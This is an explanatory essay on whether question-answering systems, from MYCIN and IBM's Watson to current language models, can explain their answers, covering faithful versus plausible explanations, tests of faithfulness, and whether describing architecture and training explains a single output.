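# Whether complex question-answering systems can explain their answers, and in what terms

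## What it means to ask a system why it gave an answer

A question-answering system is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. The most widely used ones today, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. People who rely on an answer often want to know why the system gave it. Explainable AI, the field that tries to tell them, is older than language models. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) traces the field to a surge of work on expert systems more than thirty years earlier and attributes its revival to ethical concerns and users' lack of trust.

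An expert system applied rules that human specialists had supplied, so its builders could at least point to a rule. A language model has no such list of rules, and researchers disagree about what an explanation of one of its answers should describe. Part of the disagreement is about truth, because an account can convince a reader without matching what happened inside the model. The rest is about how much a general description explains, because developers can describe how they built a system without being able to say why it gave a particular answer.

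### How a language model gets from a question to an answer

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) includes an example in which the question is an unfinished sentence, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude, Anthropic's model, completes it with "8". The animal is a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way of building that vocabulary. Developers start with single characters, find the most frequent pair of neighbouring items in their text, add that pair as a new item, and repeat until the vocabulary is large enough. This process keeps common words whole but splits rare ones into several tokens.

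Each token then becomes a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers, computing a new list for every token at every layer. The lists are the network's activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, the stack may hold anywhere from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. In simplified form the result for the token at position i is a weighted sum,

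aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over every position j up to and including i,

where xⱼ is the list of numbers for token j and the weighting αᵢⱼ grows with the similarity between the lists for i and j. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for this with a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or too wide. A model reading from left to right reaches "it" before the word that settles the matter, so the numbers for "it" may have to draw on both "chicken" and "road". In the spider sentence, whatever the network computes about legs and webs has to reach the last word, "is", because the prediction of the next token comes from that position.

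*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's article, describes the list at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the program multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. We would expect "Charles" to be very likely, and then "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added to the text. "Why did it answer Charles Darwin?" is therefore a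 question about two computations, the second of which uses the output of the first. An answer of several paragraphs takes hundreds of computations. The example answer "8" is simpler because it is a single character.

The network's weights determine what each layer does to the numbers. Serrano and colleagues compare these adjustable values to knobs on a box. Large models have billions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand. During training, the program predicts the next token of an existing text, and a formula called a loss function measures how far off the prediction was. The program then uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised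 chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness.

A prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. The activations are therefore specific to one answer, while the weights are the same for every question. Much of the confusion about explanation comes from switching between the two without saying so.

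A finished product also contains more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. If a product searches the web before answering, part of the reason for "8" lies outside the network.

### Five things that "why?" can ask for

Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and chemistry, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. The answer "8" fits neither case neatly. Developers wanted a machine that answers correctly, but no one designed the route from "webs" to "8", so that route has only a how-come answer.

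The question is even more ambiguous with language models, because someone who asks why the system answered "8" may simply want to know why 8 is correct. It is correct because spiders spin webs and have eight legs. This is a justification, which on the definition that Miller adopts gives reasons for thinking a decision good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The justification would be just as sound if the system had picked the number at random. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) likewise distinguishes "why" from "why-should". Some researchers nonetheless reserve the word "why" for something close to justification. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) follows the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing what a system does, meaning the function from its inputs to its outputs, from why that behaviour is appropriate, which depends on a regularity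 in the system's environment, in this case a fact about spiders.

Another person may want to know which words of the question mattered. Presumably "webs" and "legs" did, and "the" did not. Assigning shares of the cause to parts of the input in this way is called attribution. An attribution can be correct and still leave out what the network did with the words.

A historian or a copyright lawyer might want to know where the model learned the fact. Serrano and colleagues explain that a model comes closest to storing a fact through weights that encode which words tend to follow which. A model that completes a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence with "1776" learned the date this way. But training doesn't record which source a fact came from. Every training text adjusts the same weights, so the fact about spiders may come partly from thousands of pages, some about webs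 and others about legs.

Asking why a system gave an answer can also mean asking what computation produced it. When asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, one network might first form an internal state that represents "spider" and use it to retrieve the number of legs. Another might have seen "webs", "legs" and "8" together so often in training that it does not need that step. Both would answer "8", so Anthropic's researchers had to intervene on Claude's activations to find out which description fit the model. The computation can also be described at different levels. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) uses Marr's levels of analysis to distinguish them. An algorithmic account describes the steps and internal representations a system uses, and an implementational account describes the circuitry that carries them out.

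Gilpin and colleagues observe that anyone with access to a network can explain its computation completely by listing every operation and parameter, but such a list is useless to a human reader. ResNet, an image classifier that is tiny by the standards of today's language models, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. Explanations that people can follow leave out nearly all of this detail. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that more complete explanations are harder to understand, and that a method should be judged on how it trades completeness against intelligibility.

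Finally, "why?" can ask why systems of this kind are able to answer at all. A network that has to predict enormous quantities of text does better if it learns facts as well as grammar, and those facts remain available when someone asks a question. This architectural description applies to every answer the model gives. It would also have applied if the model had printed "6", so people dispute whether it explains any particular answer.

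Even within one of these senses, a question usually implies a comparison. Miller reports a broad finding from philosophy and psychology that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, an alternative called the foil. An answer to "Why 8 rather than 6?" would mention webs, since insects have six legs, while an answer to "Why 8 rather than a paragraph about spiders?" would mention the wording of the prompt or the model's post-training. The foil may also involve another object or another time, as when someone asks why this model answers "8" and a rival "6", or why the same product answered differently last month. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some questions have no foil, because they ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. For a system that performs billions of operations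 per token, giving such a chain is much harder than explaining why it answered "8" rather than "6".

A related distinction is between explaining one answer and explaining the whole system. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call an account of a particular output local and contrast it with mechanistic work on a model's inner workings. These categories overlap somewhat, because a researcher can also trace the mechanism behind a single output. Gilpin and colleagues make a distinction that fits the spider question better. They compare asking how an input led to an output with asking for a program's execution trace, and asking what information the network contains with asking about the program's data structures. Knowing that a model has an internal state for "spider" is knowledge of the second kind, and it does not show whether that state played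 any part in producing "8".

### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Suppose someone explains the answer "8" by saying that the model worked out that the animal was a spider and recalled that spiders have eight legs. Most readers would find this plausible whether or not the model took those steps, but it is faithful only if the model did. Another possible explanation is that "webs" and "legs" together raised the score of "8" with no intermediate step. This would persuade fewer people but might be the true explanation.

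Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what drove every answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, or how much an explanation helps a user reach a goal, as a quality to measure alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

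An explanation is "post-hoc" if a person or method constructed it after the answer, whether or not it is true. Air-crash investigators work post-hoc and often get the cause right. Similarly, a researcher can delete "webs" from the spider question, see the answer change, and report correctly that the word mattered. Sun notes that methods for highlighting influential words are typically post-hoc, which lets researchers apply them without retraining the model. Explanations built into a model can also be false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for models that are interpretable by design, because she thinks they explain themselves more faithfully than any later reconstruction. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, and they cite attention weights, which some researchers had taken as a ready-made explanation before others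 cast doubt on them. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe explainability as the use of secondary methods on models too complex to understand directly, so if "post-hoc" implied "unfaithful", most explanations of large language models would be unfaithful by definition.

### Why every test of faithfulness is indirect

An investigator checks a witness's story against independent evidence of what happened. Anyone who holds a language model's weights can inspect its arithmetic, but nobody has a separate record of its reasons in terms that a person could compare with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that human judges cannot make up for the missing record, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Human judges measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with the reasons that people think correct has the same defect, and it fails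 when the model is wrong. If Claude had printed "6", a faithful explanation would have to describe whatever produced the 6.

Researchers therefore test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests, each of which is open to doubt. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different output from the model's own. One way to apply this rule is to give people the question and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer. "Spiders have eight legs" would easily pass that test, however the network had reached its answer. The assumption is also doubtful because two programs can sort the same list of names by different procedures and always produce the same output.

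A related assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If a tester changes "spins webs" to "weaves webs" and the answer stays at "8", the explanation should stay much the same. If the explanation changes, the tester counts that against it, although the new wording might really have changed how the model computed the answer.

The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies erasure tests, in which researchers remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and check that the answer changes, or remove the lowest-ranked words and check that it does not. These tests are a form of intervention, which means changing an input or an internal state to see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. Unlike a reader's impression,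 they provide evidence from the model itself. But words seldom contribute independently. "Webs" supports the answer 8 only when "legs" is also in the sentence, so no single score for "webs" can capture its contribution. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves decline to endorse the assumption.

The tests rest on different assumptions, so they may favour different explanations. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes disagreement between attribution methods as a pressing problem, and asks how to identify the right explanation when two methods conflict. Without a record of the true reasons, nothing can settle such a conflict conclusively. The tests are also better at refuting a method than at confirming it, because one counter-example shows that it sometimes fails, while showing that it never fails would require checking a vast range of inputs.

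Jacovi and Goldberg expect a counter-example to be found for every method, because any readable explanation simplifies the model's computation and so will differ from it in some cases. They propose measuring how faithful a method is, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of input, instead of classing it as faithful or unfaithful. A method might then be faithful enough for a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable but not for one that answers questions, or faithful enough for one question but not for another.

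## Explanations read off the system's own recorded steps

Some older systems recorded their reasons in terms a person could read. A trace is a record of the steps a system executed while producing one answer. If every step has a readable meaning, the system can explain an answer by printing the part of the trace that led to it. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, worked this way. It questioned a doctor about a patient with an infection, inferred which organisms were probably causing it and recommended drugs.

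### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

The expert system MYCIN used if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example. If an organism's gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) is negative and its shape is coccus (round), the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold.

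The program stored the rule as a few lines of LISP code. The builders composed all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks. The program could therefore translate any rule into English without anyone having written an explanation of it.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and checked their conditions. A condition it could not yet settle became a new goal, which it tried to settle by applying further rules or asking the doctor. It stored each goal in a "history tree", together with the questions it had asked, the rules it had tried and why any rule had failed.

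In a sample consultation, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule that raised the question, Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did not catch it in hospital. If that is also true, the rule concludes that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one level of the tree and prints Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. The HOW command moves down the tree. If the doctor asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites Rule 027. If the doctor asks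 about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

Doctors could also ask why the program had ruled out an alternative, such as streptococcus. It then found the rules that could have led to streptococcus and reported what had stopped it from using them.

These explanations are faithful in a way few later ones can match, because the program translated the same rules it executed. But this guarantee did not extend to the rule interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rule to try next. The program did not read the interpreter's code. Scott and colleagues wrote separate routines for answering each type of question and built their own understanding of the interpreter into them. If a programmer had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, the explanations could have become false without any sign of it.

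WHY began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team saw that an English version would be useful to doctors. Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for such a program.

### Why a rule fired and why it is right

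William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its explanations to teach medical students and was surprised by how little they could do. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule did not include this reason, because MYCIN did not need it to give the right advice. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's age, it could print the rule, but it could not explain why the rule was correct.

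The order of the program's questions was equally hard to explain. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which its builders had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. Within Rule 543, however, the author had deliberately put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" so that the program would move from the general to the specific. Both orders look the same in a trace, so a reader cannot tell from it which one was deliberate.

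Clancey proposed recording what the rule writers had left out: the strategy behind the order of questions, the categories that organise diseases and symptoms, and the causal or social facts that support each rule. He described a program that did part of this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, stored its strategy as separate rules. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) includes an example in which NEOMYCIN asks about a recent hospital stay and explains that it is looking generally into the patient's medical history to round out the diagnostic information.

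William Swartout reached the same objection through a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows try the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's trace would have been little help, since it mixed medicine with bookkeeping. One line recorded that a "factor of reduction" had been set to 0.67, and others recorded additions to and removals from internal lists. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

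His solution was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the first one and record how it did so. XPLAIN started with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals until it reached basic operations. It used medical facts, for example that low potassium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, and general principles of treatment. One principle was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects worse. XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step to check for each.

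When a doctor later asked why the advisor needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could look up how that step had come about. Swartout describes how XPLAIN assembled the reply in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. The first sentence of the reply states the goal of anticipating digitalis poisoning. The next two give the matching facts, that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's rhythm, and the last gives the resulting action, a lower dose.

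XPLAIN's justifications have a better claim to faithfulness than the ones Clancey wanted to add to MYCIN, because the fact about potassium was part of the reason the advisor contained that step. MYCIN's rules came from physicians who, Clancey reports, often couldn't say why a rule was correct, or gave a reason only slowly and tentatively. A reason added afterwards could also be useful without being true. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, although biologists had discredited that account. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded such justifications as objective proof that a rule is right. He called them design rationales and thought any number could be given for or against the same rule. XPLAIN's justifications do record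 how the program came about, but they are no more reliable than the medical facts entered into it.

### Watson's evidence profiles

Hand-written rules could not cover every subject. When IBM set out to build a computer to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, its researchers sampled 20,000 questions and found that they asked for 2,500 distinct types of thing, none of which accounted for as much as 3% of the sample. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci (2010) therefore rules out large hand-crafted models as too slow, narrow and brittle. Watson, the system built by the team he led, instead searched large amounts of ordinary text and weighed what it found. In February 2011 it beat the two most successful human players.

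In *What is Watson*, Perrone (2011) illustrates the process with a clue about cell division that asks for the "liquid cushioning the nucleus". Watson's software, DeepQA, worked out that the clue was asking for a liquid. It then ran many searches and collected possible answers, including "organelle", "plasma" and "cytoplasm". It retrieved further evidence for each candidate, and over 100 different analysis programs scored that evidence.

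One of these programs estimated whether the candidate was the right type of thing. It scored "plasma" 0.7 as a liquid and "cytoplasm", the correct answer, only 0.2. But Watson also found a passage describing cytoplasm as a fluid that surrounds the nucleus, and it had learned from text that a fluid is a liquid. Other programs compared dates, places or the wording of passages. The software then combined the scores into a confidence for each candidate, using weights learned from earlier questions.

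IBM's researchers grouped the scores into a few kinds of evidence and charted them in an "evidence profile" for people to read. One of Perrone's examples is the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." Bolivia scores high on popularity because people often discuss its border dispute with Chile, but the answer is Argentina. The numbers below are invented to show how a profile compares the two countries, and the calculation is much simpler than Watson's.

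| Evidence | Weight | Argentina | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Popularity | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Right type of answer | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Confidence | | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights. For Argentina that is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.0 = 4.1. A standard formula then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

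confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total))

The two confidences need not add up to 1, because the formula assesses each candidate separately.

The profile gives an exact answer to "Why Argentina rather than Bolivia?" Location puts Argentina ahead by 1.8, popularity puts Bolivia ahead by 0.5, and the type of answer makes no difference. The contributions in this toy version are independent, unlike in a sentence, because the formula adds them up. The profile does not explain why location has a weight of 3, though Bolivia would have won with a weight of 0.5. Watson's weights are whatever values worked on past questions during training, and nobody wrote down a reason for them, so Clancey's complaint about rules also applies to the weights.

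Profiles helped IBM's engineers find faults in Watson. One clue asked for a "holy" city in Minnesota with a Bethel College and a seminary. The answer was St. Paul, but South Bend, Indiana, also has both institutions. The profile showed that Watson gave location too little weight to rank St. Paul above South Bend. The engineers also noticed that people might get the answer from the pun on "holy", so they added a program that scored puns.

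### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson's best-known mistake came in the final round of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue was about airports and the Second World War. Watson answered "Toronto" instead of "Chicago".

Ferrucci (2011), in *Smartest Machine*, a set of replies to viewers' questions, gave several reasons why Watson answered Toronto rather than Chicago. Its confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. In an ordinary round it would not have answered, but the final round required an answer. Watson gave the category little weight because *Jeopardy!* categories are a poor guide to the type of answer. Under "U.S. Cities", for instance, the answer to a clue about St. Petersburg, Florida, had been shuffleboard. Watson had also found more wartime evidence for Toronto, based on the city's Lester Pearson airport. If the clue itself included the words "This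 U.S. City", Watson ranked Chicago first and with more confidence.

The two percentages in this account come from the trace of that answer, and the evidence about the airport presumably does too, although Ferrucci gives no score for it. His point about categories comes instead from general knowledge of the system, since it describes weights that Watson applied to every clue, whatever its answer. The rules of the final round explain why Watson answered at all, but not why it preferred Toronto.

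The reworded clue is an intervention, and its result is the best evidence that the category mattered. Ferrucci also says that two copies of Watson with identical code and data would give the same responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. But the test does not show how much the airport contributed. IBM could have measured that by removing the passages about Pearson airport and running the original clue again, but Ferrucci does not mention such a test. With over 100 programs scoring the evidence and only three percentage points between the cities, many other small changes might also have reversed the result. Ferrucci's explanation is believable and probably right about the two causes it names, but there may have been many others.

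### From evidence to chains of inference

IBM wanted more than correct answers from the start. *Building Watson* (Boloker, 2011) lists "consumable justifications" among the goals of question answering and defines them as explaining why the answer is right. An evidence profile can show both why an answer is right and why Watson gave it.

Justifications mattered more once IBM took Watson into medicine. In 2013 the company was developing WatsonPaths with the Cleveland Clinic's medical college. Dice's *IBM Making Watson Show Its (Medical) Work* quotes Eric Brown, a research director at IBM, as saying that it had not necessarily been critical to know how Watson reached its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but that doctors would want to see its sources, logic and inferences. WatsonPaths was meant to lay these out as a chain of evidence from medical journals and other references, and to let doctors decide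 which pieces of evidence mattered most and add information of their own. Such a chain is closer to MYCIN's chain of rules than to a bar chart of scores, because a doctor can object to a single link. Dice reports no test of whether doctors caught more errors by using WatsonPaths.

All of these explanations depended on people deciding in advance what the parts of the system were for. Specialists supplied MYCIN's rules and their certainties. Watson learned its weights in training, but its location score had a known meaning because someone had written a program to measure location. No one wrote a part of a language model to identify animals. The model's trace can include every number behind the answer "8", which makes it more complete than MYCIN's, but none of those numbers is labeled "spider".

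## Whether describing the architecture and training explains an answer

Developers who cannot point to a rule behind an answer can still describe how they built the system. The developers of almost any chatbot now in use could truthfully say, "We trained a transformer to predict text and then tuned it on human feedback." Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, divide the tuning into three stages. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The developers use the rankings to train a second model to score responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

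The model answered "8" to the question about the animal that spins webs, but the description of its architecture and training would fit equally well if it had answered "6". The description alone therefore can't explain why the model answered "8" rather than "6".

The developer can reasonably reply that the training text included many pages about animals, that those pages gave spiders eight legs, and that a network that learns to predict such text will tend to print "8". If the pages had given spiders six legs, the model would probably have printed "6". This longer account does favour 8 over 6, but almost entirely because it includes the fact about spiders. The details about the transformer and the human feedback add very little. The account also doesn't explain the model's mistakes. If Claude had printed "6", the developer would have to add that models sometimes make mistakes, which is true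 of any wrong answer.

### What a description has to do to explain something

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. As Millière and Buckner summarise his account of causation, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed.

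By this standard, training is one of the causes of "8", because an untrained network has random weights and guesses no better than chance. But if a user changes "spins webs" to "makes honey", the right answer becomes 6. Someone who understood why the model printed "8" should have some idea whether its answer would change too, and the developer's description doesn't help predict that.

The foil, or the alternative the questioner has in mind, determines which causes are worth mentioning. Training explains why the model printed "8" rather than a random token, which an untrained network would have printed. It doesn't explain why the model printed "8" rather than "6", because the same training underlies both answers.

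In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver contrasts a description of a mechanism's parts, their activities and their organisation with a sketch, which has gaps and often hides them behind words like "process" or "encode". A developer who says that the network "processes the question" has given a sketch. It may mention layers and attention, but it doesn't identify any part that has to do with spiders or legs. Craver objects only that sketches are unfinished, and research often starts with them.

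Marr's three levels of analysis help to show what a developer's description of a network leaves out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers the goal of a computation and why it is appropriate. Here the goal is to predict the next token, and "8" is appropriate because spiders have eight legs. At the implementation level, developers know every matrix multiplication. Their description contains nothing at the algorithmic level, which would cover whether the network identified the animal before it retrieved the number.

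Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* places "what" and "why" questions at the computational level, "how" questions at the algorithmic level, and "where" questions at the implementation level. People need different answers depending on their role. Someone who was refused a loan mostly wants to know why, while an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works and where to change it.

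Kathleen Creel divides the subject slightly differently in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. With a hand-written program, a patient reader can usually work out the algorithm from the code. A language model's code mostly specifies how to multiply lists of numbers and adjust weights, and whatever procedure the model has for counting legs is in the weights. Someone could therefore read every line of the code without gaining functional transparency. Finding out that the product had searched the web before a particular answer would take run transparency, since that can't be learned from the code or the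 algorithm.

### Understanding a network through its learning rule

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) defend the developer's description in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in ordinary university courses. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and they know of no one who feels that they grasp how it works. They conclude that, at least for now, we understand neural networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn.

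Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules, which people can understand, will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly compact description of good play in Go, although writers of instructional books have long tried. Lillicrap and Kording think that general knowledge of the world is even harder to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones, and no principle generates that list. A network that performs as well as a person has to store a huge number of such facts, so Lillicrap and Kording expect any short description of the trained network to leave out most of what makes it work. The architecture, the learning rule and the loss function, by contrast, fit into a few equations.

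They also prefer the code for a practical reason, which is that someone who knows the learning rule can alter it to build a network for a different task, whereas the finished weights are useful mainly for the task they already perform. Woodward would recognise this as a kind of understanding, because it supports predictions about what would have happened if the developers had done something else.

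Knowing a network's architecture and training does not explain its individual answers. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they cannot say how a network classifies a picture as a cat or a dog, except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. Someone who asks why a model answered "8" wants the explanation they say they cannot give. Their compression argument is also weaker for single answers than for entire networks. An explanation of "8" doesn't have to include what the model knows about balloons, and the part of its knowledge that concerns spiders and legs might be small enough to describe. They allow that someone may eventually find a readable description of a trained network, and researchers have since traced parts of the computation behind particular answers.

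In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan defends opaque models on different grounds. She argues that when scientists use a model to learn about the world, the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than a lack of detail about how the model works. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they know little about its weights. There is no comparable evidence for a network that supposedly detects people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and a list of its weights would not provide any.

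Sullivan's argument seems right about zoology. A person who wants to learn about spiders from a language model should check whether its answers agree with what biologists have found, and a map of the network would add little. But "Why did the model print 8?" is a question about the model. Facts about spiders can't answer it, and Sullivan does not claim they can.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

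The best evidence that a general description can explain behaviour comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues borrow their method from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. A biologist who knew how the two birds lived could have predicted this without examining their brains. McCoy and colleagues try to predict the behaviour of language models in the same way, from the task and text the models were trained on and the kind of network they are.

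*Embers of Autoregression* predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. It predicted a smaller effect from the probability of the input. These predictions cover even tasks in which probability should not matter.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" To decode the message, a reader just moves each letter back 13 places, whether or not the result is a likely thing for anyone to write. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a language model might nonetheless be influenced by likelihood:

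P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of a decoded sentence given the coded text. On the right, the first term measures how well the sentence fits the code, and the second measures how common the sentence is in general. If the model shifted letters perfectly, every wrong sentence would have a fit of zero, leaving only the right one. But a neural network seldom assigns a probability of exactly zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct sentence fits the code 90 times better than a wrong one. If both are equally common, the odds are 90 to 1 in favor of the correct sentence. If the correct sentence is a thousand times rarer, the odds become 90 to 1,000, or about 11 to 1 in favor of the wrong one.

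McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level. They don't claim that the network performs this multiplication, and they say it might produce the same behaviour in some other way.

To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable version of each by substituting unlikely words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a still less probable one by shuffling most of the words. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly but only 13% of the least probable. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. In a separate test, GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly, which suggests that its use of tokens instead of letters doesn't fully explain the errors.

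The task's frequency also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, because online forum users use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Later models do much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared but returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1 also reasoned at greater length on rarer tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from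 the first letter of each word, as is usual, and 99.9% when forming them from the second letter, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on single seven-letter words with all 25 possible shifts, and asked them to reason step by step. GPT-4o got 79.5% right. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later reasoning model, got 98.4% at its highest setting. All the words came from the most probable group, so the result shows that o3-mini could decode the cipher but does not show whether improbable answers were still harder. Both models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. As accuracy approaches 100%, it becomes a poor test of whether improbable answers are harder, and counting tokens may be the only way to tell.

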